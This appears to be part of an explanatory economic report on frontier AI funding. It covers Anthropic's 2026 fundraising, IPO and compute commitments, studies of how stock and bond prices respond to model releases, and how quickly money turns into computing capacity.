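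A general boom in AI should have raised both companies' prices, so it probably explains little of Anthropic's rise that month. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's previous price dated from February and OpenAI's from March, so Anthropic's was more out of date. Investors also seem to have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but they had begun to do so before the preview.

Few holders were selling when the price reached $1 trillion in late April, and a handful of eager buyers can push up the price of a small block of shares. Investors may not have been willing to buy the whole company, or even 5% of it, at that price. The May round, at a slightly lower valuation, is better evidence of what investors would pay for a large stake, because they put in $50 billion of new money.

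Two other details suggest that revenue attracted investors more than demonstrations did. Investors' offers kept rising after Anthropic released the model Opus 4.7 in April, although users disliked it, according to Mowshowitz. The prospect of a listing also made private shares more attractive, as in the internet boom. On 1 June, four days after the May round, Anthropic (2026) said it had confidentially submitted a draft of its listing documents.

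Revenue growth was probably the main reason for Anthropic's new valuation, with Mythos contributing modestly. The preview may have had a larger effect on the timing of the fundraising. Anthropic was growing so fast that it could have raised money on similar terms a few months later, but investors who had just heard about Mythos had a reason to make offers immediately.

### The listing in November

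Anthropic's revenue growth slowed during the summer. Revenue rose 144% in the second quarter, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and 47% in the third, to $17.0 billion. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled that summer relative to OpenAI and other rivals, partly because its models had disappointed users.

Anthropic's share price still held up. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company was trading at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, based on data from Caplight, which tracks sales of private shares. By then Anthropic had become stricter about who could buy its shares, and the resulting scarcity may have raised the price.

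On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of that range. The next day Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale had grown to 980 million shares at $83 each. That came to $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in its June listing, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) noted.

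The total depends on what one includes:

| Part of the sale | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 980 million shares sold at pricing | $81.3 billion | $81.3 billion |
| 147 million extra shares bought by the banks running the sale | $12.2 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Shares sold privately to seven technology companies | $26.0 billion | $119.5 billion |

When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion. The rest went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Including the private sale, Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees.

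The seven private buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google's $10 billion came from exercising the option in its 2026 financing agreement, and that AMD's $2.5 billion met part of a promise it had made in July. It also linked Nvidia's $10 billion to a 2025 agreement to invest up to that amount, but this link is less certain because Nvidia seems to have paid part of that sum in the February round. At least $12.5 billion of the $26 billion therefore came from arrangements made before the listing. Investors made some of these arrangements after seeing Mythos and perhaps others before.

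Press reports also disagreed about the company's value. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put it at $1.5 trillion at the offer price. A day later, Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at $1.3 trillion, although the shares had risen by 17%. The two figures apparently included different shares. According to Cape Fear Advisors, 13.2 billion shares existed after the sale, worth $1.10 trillion at $83 each. With the shares that Anthropic may have to issue to employees, Amazon and others, the total is 18.1 billion, worth $1.51 trillion.

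November's larger share count seems to be the right one to compare with May's $965 billion valuation. Forge lists a price of $589.01 a share for the May round, which implies about 1.64 billion shares. The larger count, minus the newly sold shares, is about ten times that, which would fit a ten-for-one split. May's price would then be about $59 per new share, and the listing price was 41% higher. Annual revenue, measured as in the table above, had risen by 44%, which is enough to explain the higher price without a further boost from Mythos.

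Most of the rise since May had also happened by September. Excluding the money raised in the listing, the $1.51 trillion valuation comes to about $1.4 trillion, which is almost the same as Caplight's September figure if Caplight counted shares the same way.

Trading on 19 November began at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. Within about half an hour the shares had fallen to around $97, and they closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Buyers at the opening price had lost 13% by the close. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3%, so some of that loss may have been due to the wider market.

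At the closing price, the shares Anthropic sold to the public and to the seven companies would have brought in about $20 billion more. Anthropic might not have found enough buyers at that price, but the difference is large compared with most AI funding rounds, and more than three times the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in October 2024.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in its March round, slightly more than Anthropic received from its listing and more than Anthropic's February and May rounds combined. OpenAI had not lacked money, even though buyers of existing shares preferred Anthropic. OpenAI's listing is now likely to come in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

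### What Anthropic has promised to spend on compute

In October and November, press reports of Anthropic's compute commitments ranged from $567 billion to over $900 billion. The lowest figure comes from the headline of Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Mowshowitz read the same October filing and put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. A few days earlier, Parekh had reported $750 billion from a draft of the filing, but that figure included up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation.

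Anthropic's October filing left blank the total value of its purchase commitments and leases. The company supplied the figure in an amendment on 2 November, in which it also warned that it might soon reach one of its own safety thresholds. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a total of about $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). This is the best figure for Anthropic's total commitments.

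AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) attributes about $213.8 billion of the 2 November total to agreements that Anthropic or its suppliers could still end, or that depended on conditions. The remaining commitments, roughly $680 billion, were firmer. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their machines. These payments fall due only as the three companies deliver the capacity.

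Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the year after September 2026, and to incur $451.6 billion, about half of the total, by the end of 2030. It had $131 billion on hand in October, and the listing raised its available money to nearly $250 billion. That is more than three times the first year's payments, but only a little over half of what it expects to incur by the end of 2030. Revenue or further borrowing will have to cover the rest.

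In the short run, Anthropic was limited more by computing power than by money. During the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, at significantly higher prices than in its long-term deals. This spending was the biggest reason a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million.

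## How stock and bond prices respond to new AI models

A funding round takes weeks or months to arrange, so it always reflects other news besides the demonstration that came before it. Listed shares and government bonds trade every working day, so researchers can study a much shorter period. They usually do this with an event study, which compares an asset's price around a dated event with the price expected without it.

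### Expected and abnormal returns

The researcher first estimates an expected return. The simplest way is to use the share's beta, its past sensitivity to the whole market. If a share has a beta of 1.2 and the market rises 1% on the day of a release, its expected return is 1.2%. If the share actually rises 3%, the other 1.8% is its abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − beta × market return

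The researcher then adds up the abnormal returns over a chosen window of days. A short window can miss price moves caused by leaks before the event or by investors who are slow to understand it, but a longer window includes more unrelated news. If unrelated news typically moves a share by 2% a day, the typical move over eleven days is about 2% × √11, or 6.6%, so an event that added 5% to the share's value could easily go unnoticed.

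Averaging price changes across many shares cancels out news about single companies, but not news that affects similar companies at the same time. To cancel out that shared news, a researcher needs many events, preferably far apart. If two laboratories release models five days apart, a price change between the releases could be a late response to the first model or an early response to the second.

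### The two weeks after ChatGPT

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, studied how ChatGPT's release affected companies that might use such tools. They had an OpenAI model score each of the 19,265 work tasks in a US government list covering 923 occupations. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it took, 0.5 if it could do so only with extra software built on top, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure was the average score of its tasks, and a company's exposure was the average across its occupations, weighted by how many of its employees worked in each. The employee data came from online profiles from before ChatGPT's release.

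This gave exposure scores for 2,518 listed American companies. IBM and S&P Global scored high, while Starbucks and Walmart scored low. The researchers sorted the companies into five groups by score and calculated the return from buying the top group and betting against the bottom one.

From 30 November to 14 December 2022, the top group beat the bottom group by 0.44% a day after adjusting for the market, or almost 5% in total. The two groups had shown no clear difference in trend beforehand, and the gap did not close afterwards. In the first version of the paper, from May 2023, Eisfeldt and colleagues reported that the gap had passed 9% by the end of March. Part of that rise came in early March, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4.

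Stock prices can adjust to a profit warning in minutes, but they responded slowly to ChatGPT. Anyone could try it on the first day, but investors apparently needed longer to work out which employers stood to gain.

On the day ChatGPT was released, the chair of the US Federal Reserve signalled slower interest-rate rises, and the S&P 500 rose about 3%. The Fed's next rate decision came on the last day of the study window. Interest-rate news affects some companies more than others, and it may especially affect those with many office workers. When Eisfeldt and colleagues adjusted for five common patterns in share returns instead of the market alone, the daily gap shrank to 0.35%. The gap was about the same when they excluded technology companies. Interest rates therefore probably don't explain the whole gap, but a study of one fortnight can't rule out that they explain some of it.

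### R1 and the releases since

Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, ran a similar test on DeepSeek's R1. Zhao measured exposure by how often a company's managers had mentioned generative AI in calls with investors in 2023 and 2024. Over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January 2025, companies with high exposure gained about 1.2% relative to the rest. Companies that sold AI models or the hardware behind them had abnormal returns of −4.6% on average. Investors seem to have judged that a cheap model anyone could download was good for companies that use AI and bad for those that supply it.

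The study is a preliminary draft, and Zhao ended the window on the day public attention peaked, a date nobody could have known in advance. Donald Trump's inauguration also fell on the day of R1's release. To account for the inauguration, Zhao sorted companies by how often they had mentioned tariffs or the election, and found no similar gap. The result held with other windows and did not reverse over the following month. The direction of the effect is fairly credible, but its exact size is less so.

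*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers many more events. It compares the shares that had recently been most sensitive to AI with those that had been least sensitive. Over the three trading days around each of 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, the most sensitive shares outperformed the least sensitive by about 1.1% on average. Around 36 releases by other companies, the gap was about 0.3%. When the window was extended to five days after the release, the gaps were 1.2% and 0.7%.

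### Bond yields around 30 releases

Share prices can rise because investors expect one industry to take profits from another. US government bonds, known as Treasuries, have no direct connection to AI, so a change in their prices in response to a new model would suggest that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding the bond until it is repaid. The payments are fixed, so the yield falls when the price rises.

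Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied yields around major model releases. The July 2026 version of the paper uses 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, chosen because their models most often ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. Not every date marks a demonstration. For example, Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 but did not open it to the public until March.

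Long-term bond yields fell around the releases, by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. That is a large move for this market and adds about 1% to the price of a bond that makes a single payment in ten years. Yields were still lower 30 trading days (about six weeks) later. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries fell too.

Most of the fall came before the release, starting 10 to 15 trading days ahead of it. The few outside testers who sometimes see a model early seem unlikely to have moved one of the world's largest markets so far ahead of a typical release. The evaluation group METR, for instance, got a version of GPT-4.5 only a week before the public did. Rumours and laboratories' own hints may have contributed, or the cause may be something other than AI.

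The windows also overlap heavily. Andrews and Farboodi's longer window runs from 30 trading days before a release to 30 after, or 61 days. Thirty such windows total 1,830 days, but the whole period had only about 800 trading days, so the average day fell inside more than two windows. To handle this, they treated each day's change in yield as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. A day that came ten days after one release and five days before another was assigned one effect for each. This works only if the effects add up and every release has the same effect a given number of days before or after it. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that this assumption is imperfect.

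### Could it be chance?

With so few events, standard statistical formulas are unreliable. Andrews and Farboodi instead drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counted how often the random dates gave results as extreme as the real ones. This test assumes that laboratories choose their release dates independently, but one release can hurry the next. A second test therefore kept the real spacing between releases and shifted all the dates earlier or later in the yield data by up to 199 trading days. This required data from long after each release, so the test could use only the 22 dates before July 2025.

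They also separated good news from bad using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. They counted a release as "faster" than expected if the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around that release. There were 17 "faster" releases and 13 "slower" ones.

The table gives the probability of seeing changes this extreme if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for the number of maturities tested. Researchers commonly treat anything below 0.05 as significant.

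| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted calendar, 15 days either side | Shifted calendar, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is good for the shorter window and the faster releases. The claim that yields stay low for six weeks has weaker support. It passes only one of the two tests, and only for the faster releases.

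The fall in yields around faster releases did not depend on any one date. This matters because GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude both came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors were already rushing into Treasuries. Removing certain pairs or trios of dates made the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fell. The fall at long maturities remained significant after Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

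They found no clear response in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares. This doesn't contradict the share studies, which compared groups of companies with one another. Some companies can gain at others' expense while the index stays flat, and the price of a single stock such as Nvidia's is very noisy over twelve weeks.

### Why simple theory predicts higher yields

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. They would rather spend now, and borrowers must offer a higher return to persuade them to lend. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. The same is true if they expect it to make everything so plentiful that money stops mattering. In a standard model of saving, the long-term yield after inflation is roughly:

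yield ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + annual chance of an extreme outcome − allowance for uncertainty

An extreme outcome here means either extinction or unlimited plenty, and γ again measures investors' dislike of risk. Andrews and Farboodi set γ at 2, so an extra percentage point of expected growth should raise the yield by two percentage points. Impressive AI models should therefore push yields up.

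In the earlier version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi read the fall in yields through this model, and they keep that reading as one possibility. It implies that investors lowered their expectations of growth, their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome, or both. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* took this as a possible sign that investors doubt AI will do much for American living standards. (The article refers to "falling bond prices", but prices rise when yields fall.)

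The implied changes are too large to be convincing. If changes in expected growth alone explain the fall, the average release must have cut expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to about 1.5 points, most of the growth a rich country normally expects. If changes in the chance of extreme outcomes alone explain it, investors must have cut the yearly chance of one by almost 3 percentage points in total. That is possible only if they put it at 3% or more when ChatGPT came out.

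Extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries that mature on the same date would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. But long-dated ordinary Treasuries rose in price relative to protected ones around the releases, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

Growth could also speed up without benefiting the people who buy bonds. Andrews and Farboodi discuss a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI enriches shareholders while cautious savers fear for their wages and buy safe bonds. In another model, by Ricardo Caballero, the gains go to wealthy households that save most of what they receive, and some of those savings go into bonds. Either model could explain lower yields even if investors are not pessimistic about AI.

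### Does AI make government debt safer?

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that investors may see AI as good news for the federal budget. Tax revenue rises slightly faster than the economy because growing incomes push people into higher tax brackets, while spending on programmes such as Medicare depends mainly on how many people are old enough to claim. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue and save only $43 billion of such spending. Faster growth should leave more money to repay bondholders.

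Kung, Lustig and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 points of annual growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 0.7 points, though a later passage in the same article implies a fall of about one point. In Andrews and Farboodi's earlier sample of 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. If the 0.7-point estimate is right, investors could have caused that fall by raising their growth forecast by only about 0.013 points per release, which is much easier to believe than a collapse in expected growth.

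However, the estimate relies on fragile assumptions. Official projections have the government running deficits for the next 30 years, so the entire value of its debt today depends on surpluses after 2055 that no current policy would produce. Congress might also spend the gains from AI on tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

The argument also requires bond investors to respond to budget news. Lustig (2026) writes in *America's Risky Debt* that Treasuries sell off after bad budget news. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default around the releases. That insurance doesn't cover the government inflating its debt away, which is more likely than default for a government that prints its own currency. But lower inflation risk would not explain why yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell. If only the government had become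 safer, the gap between government and corporate bond yields should have widened around the faster releases, and it did not. AI may have made companies look safer too, so this evidence is not decisive, but overall it counts somewhat against Kung, Lustig and Paron.

None of these explains why yields fell on good news but didn't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news may not have been bad. Forecasts on a different Metaculus question, about the chance of human-level AI before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the slower releases and 1.3 points around the faster ones.

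### Open models and the opposite result

Almost all the releases in Andrews and Farboodi's sample were closed models, which customers can use only through the laboratory or its partners. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and covered 24 closed releases and 23 open ones. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, 30-year yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points for closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points for open ones. The average change across all 47 releases was close to zero.

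The rise in yields around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, and some of Björkegren's tests could not distinguish it from the general trend. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger. Neither the models' performance nor the nationality of the laboratories releasing open models explained that difference.

If the result is right, it is a problem for both the growth reading and the safer-debt reading. Good open and closed models should both raise expected growth, so yields should move in the same direction after either is released. The opposite movements make more sense if investors care about who gets the benefits. A closed model's profits go to a few companies and their shareholders, who may save much of the money. An open model lets thousands of companies build their own systems, perhaps with borrowed money, which would push yields up.

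The pattern may also be partly chance. Andrews and Farboodi's strongest result depends on the distinction between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference between the two groups. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, the fall around faster releases remained but was less significant. More data are needed because the results change this much with the list of models.

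The total size of the effect is another reason for caution. Björkegren notes that Andrews and Farboodi's earlier estimates imply that releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by a combined 1.5 percentage points. Yet the ten-year yield was higher at the end of 2025 than when ChatGPT came out. Either other forces raised yields by more than AI lowered them, or the effect of each release was smaller or shorter-lived than estimated.

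### From prices to cash

These studies show that investors' beliefs can change within days or weeks of a new model's release, and sometimes before it, but they do not show money reaching a laboratory. The gains after ChatGPT went to shareholders of companies such as IBM, and a higher Treasury price benefits people who already own Treasuries.

Cheaper borrowing is one possible link. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on the bonds of financially sound companies also fell around faster releases. But if a release lowered the yield by 0.1 percentage points on all $305 billion of the AI-related bonds that the Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue in 2026, the companies would save only about $305 million a year, very little compared with their spending on data centres. Their borrowing may also raise yields. Bond managers quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds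 competition* (2026) say the flood of corporate bonds is adding to long-term yields.

To measure how quickly investment follows a demonstration, researchers would need the dates of every investor's first approach, offer, signature and payment, including for funding rounds that followed no demonstration. Laboratories and investors have these records but rarely publish them. Anthropic's listing will help a little, because researchers can now run an event study on a frontier laboratory's own shares and compare the result with the cash it reports each quarter. However, quarterly figures don't show the week in which a payment arrived.

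## How quickly money becomes computing power

How quickly an AI laboratory can turn money into computing power depends mostly on what has already been built. Renting machines that another company is already running takes weeks. Installing new chips in a finished building takes months. Building a new data centre with a new power supply usually takes years.

Researchers add up the computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the number of calculations per second listed on the specification sheet of an Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. Data-centre owners more often quote the electricity their machines can draw. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts that to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

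### The lease of Colossus 1

Anthropic's shortage of computers in the spring of 2026 came from unexpectedly fast growth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but that revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a rate of 80-fold a year, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reported. (Tripling every quarter gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 over a year.)

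On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The companies kept the terms private at first, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Anthropic expected more than 300 megawatts of capacity, or over 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month. It raised several usage limits for its customers on the day of the announcement.

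SpaceX could hand over a working data centre, Colossus 1, because its own AI laboratory, xAI, had little use for it. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said xAI had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Harrison Rolfes of the data firm PitchBook told Axios that demand for xAI's chatbot, Grok, never grew enough to fill Colossus 1. The Information had reported that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though inefficient software may partly explain the low figure. SpaceX was also preparing for its June listing, and renting idle machines to a large tenant would bring in revenue.

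SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May in its listing documents (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity ramped up. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the three-year total in its headline. But either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic is firmly committed to only about three months' fees, or $3.75 billion.

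The full rent was half of Anthropic's monthly revenue at April's run rate ($30 billion / 12 = $2.5 billion). Anthropic announced the lease about a month after it previewed Mythos and three weeks before it announced its $65 billion round, so it didn't have to wait for that money. Demand was growing so fast that Anthropic would probably have wanted the lease even without Mythos.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 at a million or more, and the world's running total at about 16 million. The lease therefore added up to 30% to Anthropic's end-2025 compute but amounted to only about 2% of the world's. Epoch's September estimates, of about 280,000 for Colossus 1 and 1.19 million for Anthropic, lower Anthropic's increase to 24%, but because Anthropic's total is uncertain, the increase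 could be anywhere from 16% to 33%.

The world's total did not change at all, because xAI gave up what Anthropic gained.

Anthropic probably paid extra for speed. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026 for $920 million a month, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If these are Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, as Epoch presumes, they equal about 280,000 H100s and cost roughly $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. Epoch puts the price in Meta's long cloud contracts of 2025 at $1.20 to $1.50 an hour. At Google's rate, Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would rent about 380,000 H100-equivalents, which is all of Colossus 1 plus about 100,000 H100-equivalents from Colossus 2. SpaceX has not said how much of Colossus 2 the lease includes, so Anthropic's actual rate could be higher or lower. Anthropic is also paying some of the extra for flexibility,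 since it can leave at 90 days' notice.

A laboratory can rent this way only if someone has spare machines. Cloud companies have promised much of their capacity to customers under long contracts, and by May 2026 hourly rents for AI chips had risen about 30% that year. The notice period is also a risk for Anthropic, since SpaceX could take the machines back within three months if xAI needed them.

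### New chips in finished buildings

If nobody has machines to spare, the next quickest option is to install new chips in a building that already has power and cooling. Epoch AI assumes that six weeks to six months pass between a chip maker recording a sale and the chips running in a data centre, though it has little direct evidence. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. A new chip design can add months. Many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 systems received them in early 2025 but could not use them straight away because the racks overheated.

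Manufacturers have to make the chips before anyone can install them. In 2025 the main limits on production were memory and packaging rather than processors, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An AI processor needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, and advanced packaging joins the two on a single base. A laboratory with new money can outbid other buyers for these parts, but it can't quickly increase the number that factories make.

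The year after ChatGPT's release shows how soon production can respond. The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates of the Nvidia and Google chips sold in each quarter. The first total is slightly too low because the data on Google's chips start a month late.

| Quarter | Compute sold (H100-equivalents) | Of which H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2022 | 91,000 | 32,000 |
| January to March 2023 | 117,000 | 57,000 |
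| April to June 2023 | 245,000 | 151,000 |
| July to September 2023 | 394,000 | 260,000 |
| October to December 2023 | 534,000 | 422,000 |

Sales rose modestly in the first full quarter after ChatGPT's release, more than doubled in the second, and had grown almost sixfold by the end of the year. ChatGPT's release was not the only cause. Nvidia had started selling the H100 a few months earlier, and customers would have replaced older chips with it anyway. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 may also have contributed. Still, chip makers seem to have needed about six months to increase output substantially, at a time when the industry was small.

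Growth has since been steadier. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, although laboratories have released many other impressive models. Individual suppliers can still make sudden jumps. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the compute it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips, and each was more powerful. It must have arranged most of that production well before the quarter began.

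### New buildings and new power

A new data centre takes much longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt, based partly on the builders' projections. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gave a typical time of 2.1 years.

These times are rough estimates. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or local permits show that builders are clearing the land. It usually assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after the roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment is still missing. The count leaves out time spent finding land and negotiating for electricity, so a laboratory may wait longer than 2.1 years for its money to become compute.

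The laboratory may also get some compute much sooner, because owners open large sites in stages. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, 250,000 that December and 510,000 the following May.

xAI has been the fastest builder. By its own account, it fitted out Colossus 1 in 122 days after others had told it to expect 24 months, according to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It saved time by using a former Electrolux factory instead of putting up a new building. For Colossus 2 it planned to reach a gigawatt in 12 months, by February 2026. At the end of March SpaceX reported about 1.0 gigawatt for its whole fleet, including Colossus 1, so Colossus 2 was probably slightly late. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch counts the power for cooling and SpaceX may not.

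Electricity is a bigger problem locally than nationally. AI data centres in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, at most about 5% of the country's generating capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But a one-gigawatt campus uses as much power as a large nuclear plant produces (Quartz, 2026). The local grid may need new transmission lines and substations before it can connect a customer of that size, and money can do little to speed up permits and construction along the route.

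Many announced data-centre projects don't open on time. Nearly 600 projects, totalling over 30 gigawatts, were once due to open in 2026. SynMax, which sells construction data, now thinks about 200 of them, totalling around 10 gigawatts, are likely to open this year. Some of the others may never have had a customer, so the same failure rate shouldn't be assumed for sites that a frontier laboratory has already agreed to rent.

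Four recent deals show how much the wait varies, even between contracts that one laboratory signed in the same spring:

| Deal | Date | When the capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and SpaceX: Colossus 1 | May 2026 | Within the month |
| Meta and CoreWeave: $14.2 billion of cloud capacity | September 2025 | At most about a third of the full amount by early 2026 |
| Anthropic and Amazon: up to 5 gigawatts | April 2026 | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, the rest later |
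| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom: 5 gigawatts | April 2026 | From 2027 |

Money is a less pressing limit for now. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on frontier laboratories' compute. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), hyperscalers were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and were still not buying enough compute to meet demand. Part of that spending pays for sites and power contracts that will add capacity only in later years. Financing could become a more pressing limit, because Epoch expected that by the third quarter of 2026 five of the largest builders would be spending more than their operations brought in.

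### Who had the compute at the end of 2025

Frontier laboratories set off the boom in AI chips, but they probably used less than half of the chips. The table gives Epoch's September 2026 estimates and each laboratory's share of a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents. The ranges are Epoch's 90% intervals.

| Laboratory | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
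| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The five together had about 38%. Epoch AI's estimates in May were similar, at 10 to 15% for OpenAI alone and 15 to 20% for OpenAI and Anthropic together. The world's other AI chips did work such as recommending videos, choosing advertisements and running smaller companies' models.

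The world total is uncertain. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the figure of 16 million assumes that chips take one quarter to start running. If they take two quarters, the total falls to 12 million and the five laboratories' share rises to 51%. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are the least reliable because neither parent company publishes how much compute its laboratory gets.

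OpenAI's figures are better because it disclosed its own power capacity. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Capacity therefore grew almost tenfold in two years, and newer chips raised the increase in compute to about 17-fold. Almost nine-tenths of the capacity OpenAI had three years after ChatGPT's release arrived in the last two of those years. By then its growing revenue and later funding rounds probably mattered more than the original demonstration.

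### If two leaders keep growing faster than the world

Epoch AI gives a simple example of how concentrated compute could become. Suppose the two leading laboratories hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they have every year, while the world's total triples. Each year their share grows by a factor of 4/3, so after t years it is:

share = 0.2 × (4/3)^t

The share doubles to 40% after about 2.4 years and reaches 80% after 4.8. The formula must fail before the end of the sixth year, because by then it gives a share above 100%, and in practice it would probably fail earlier. Once the leaders' share passes two-thirds, another year at these rates would require everyone else to use fewer chips than the year before. The leaders would then have to buy out other users or wait for factories to expand.

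The doubling time doesn't depend on the starting share, only on how much faster the leaders grow than the world. Small changes in either growth rate therefore matter a great deal:

| Leaders' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Share doubles after | Share rises from 20% to 80% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
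| 3.4× | 2.6× | 2.6 years | 5.2 years |
| 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |
| 3× | 3× | Never | Never |

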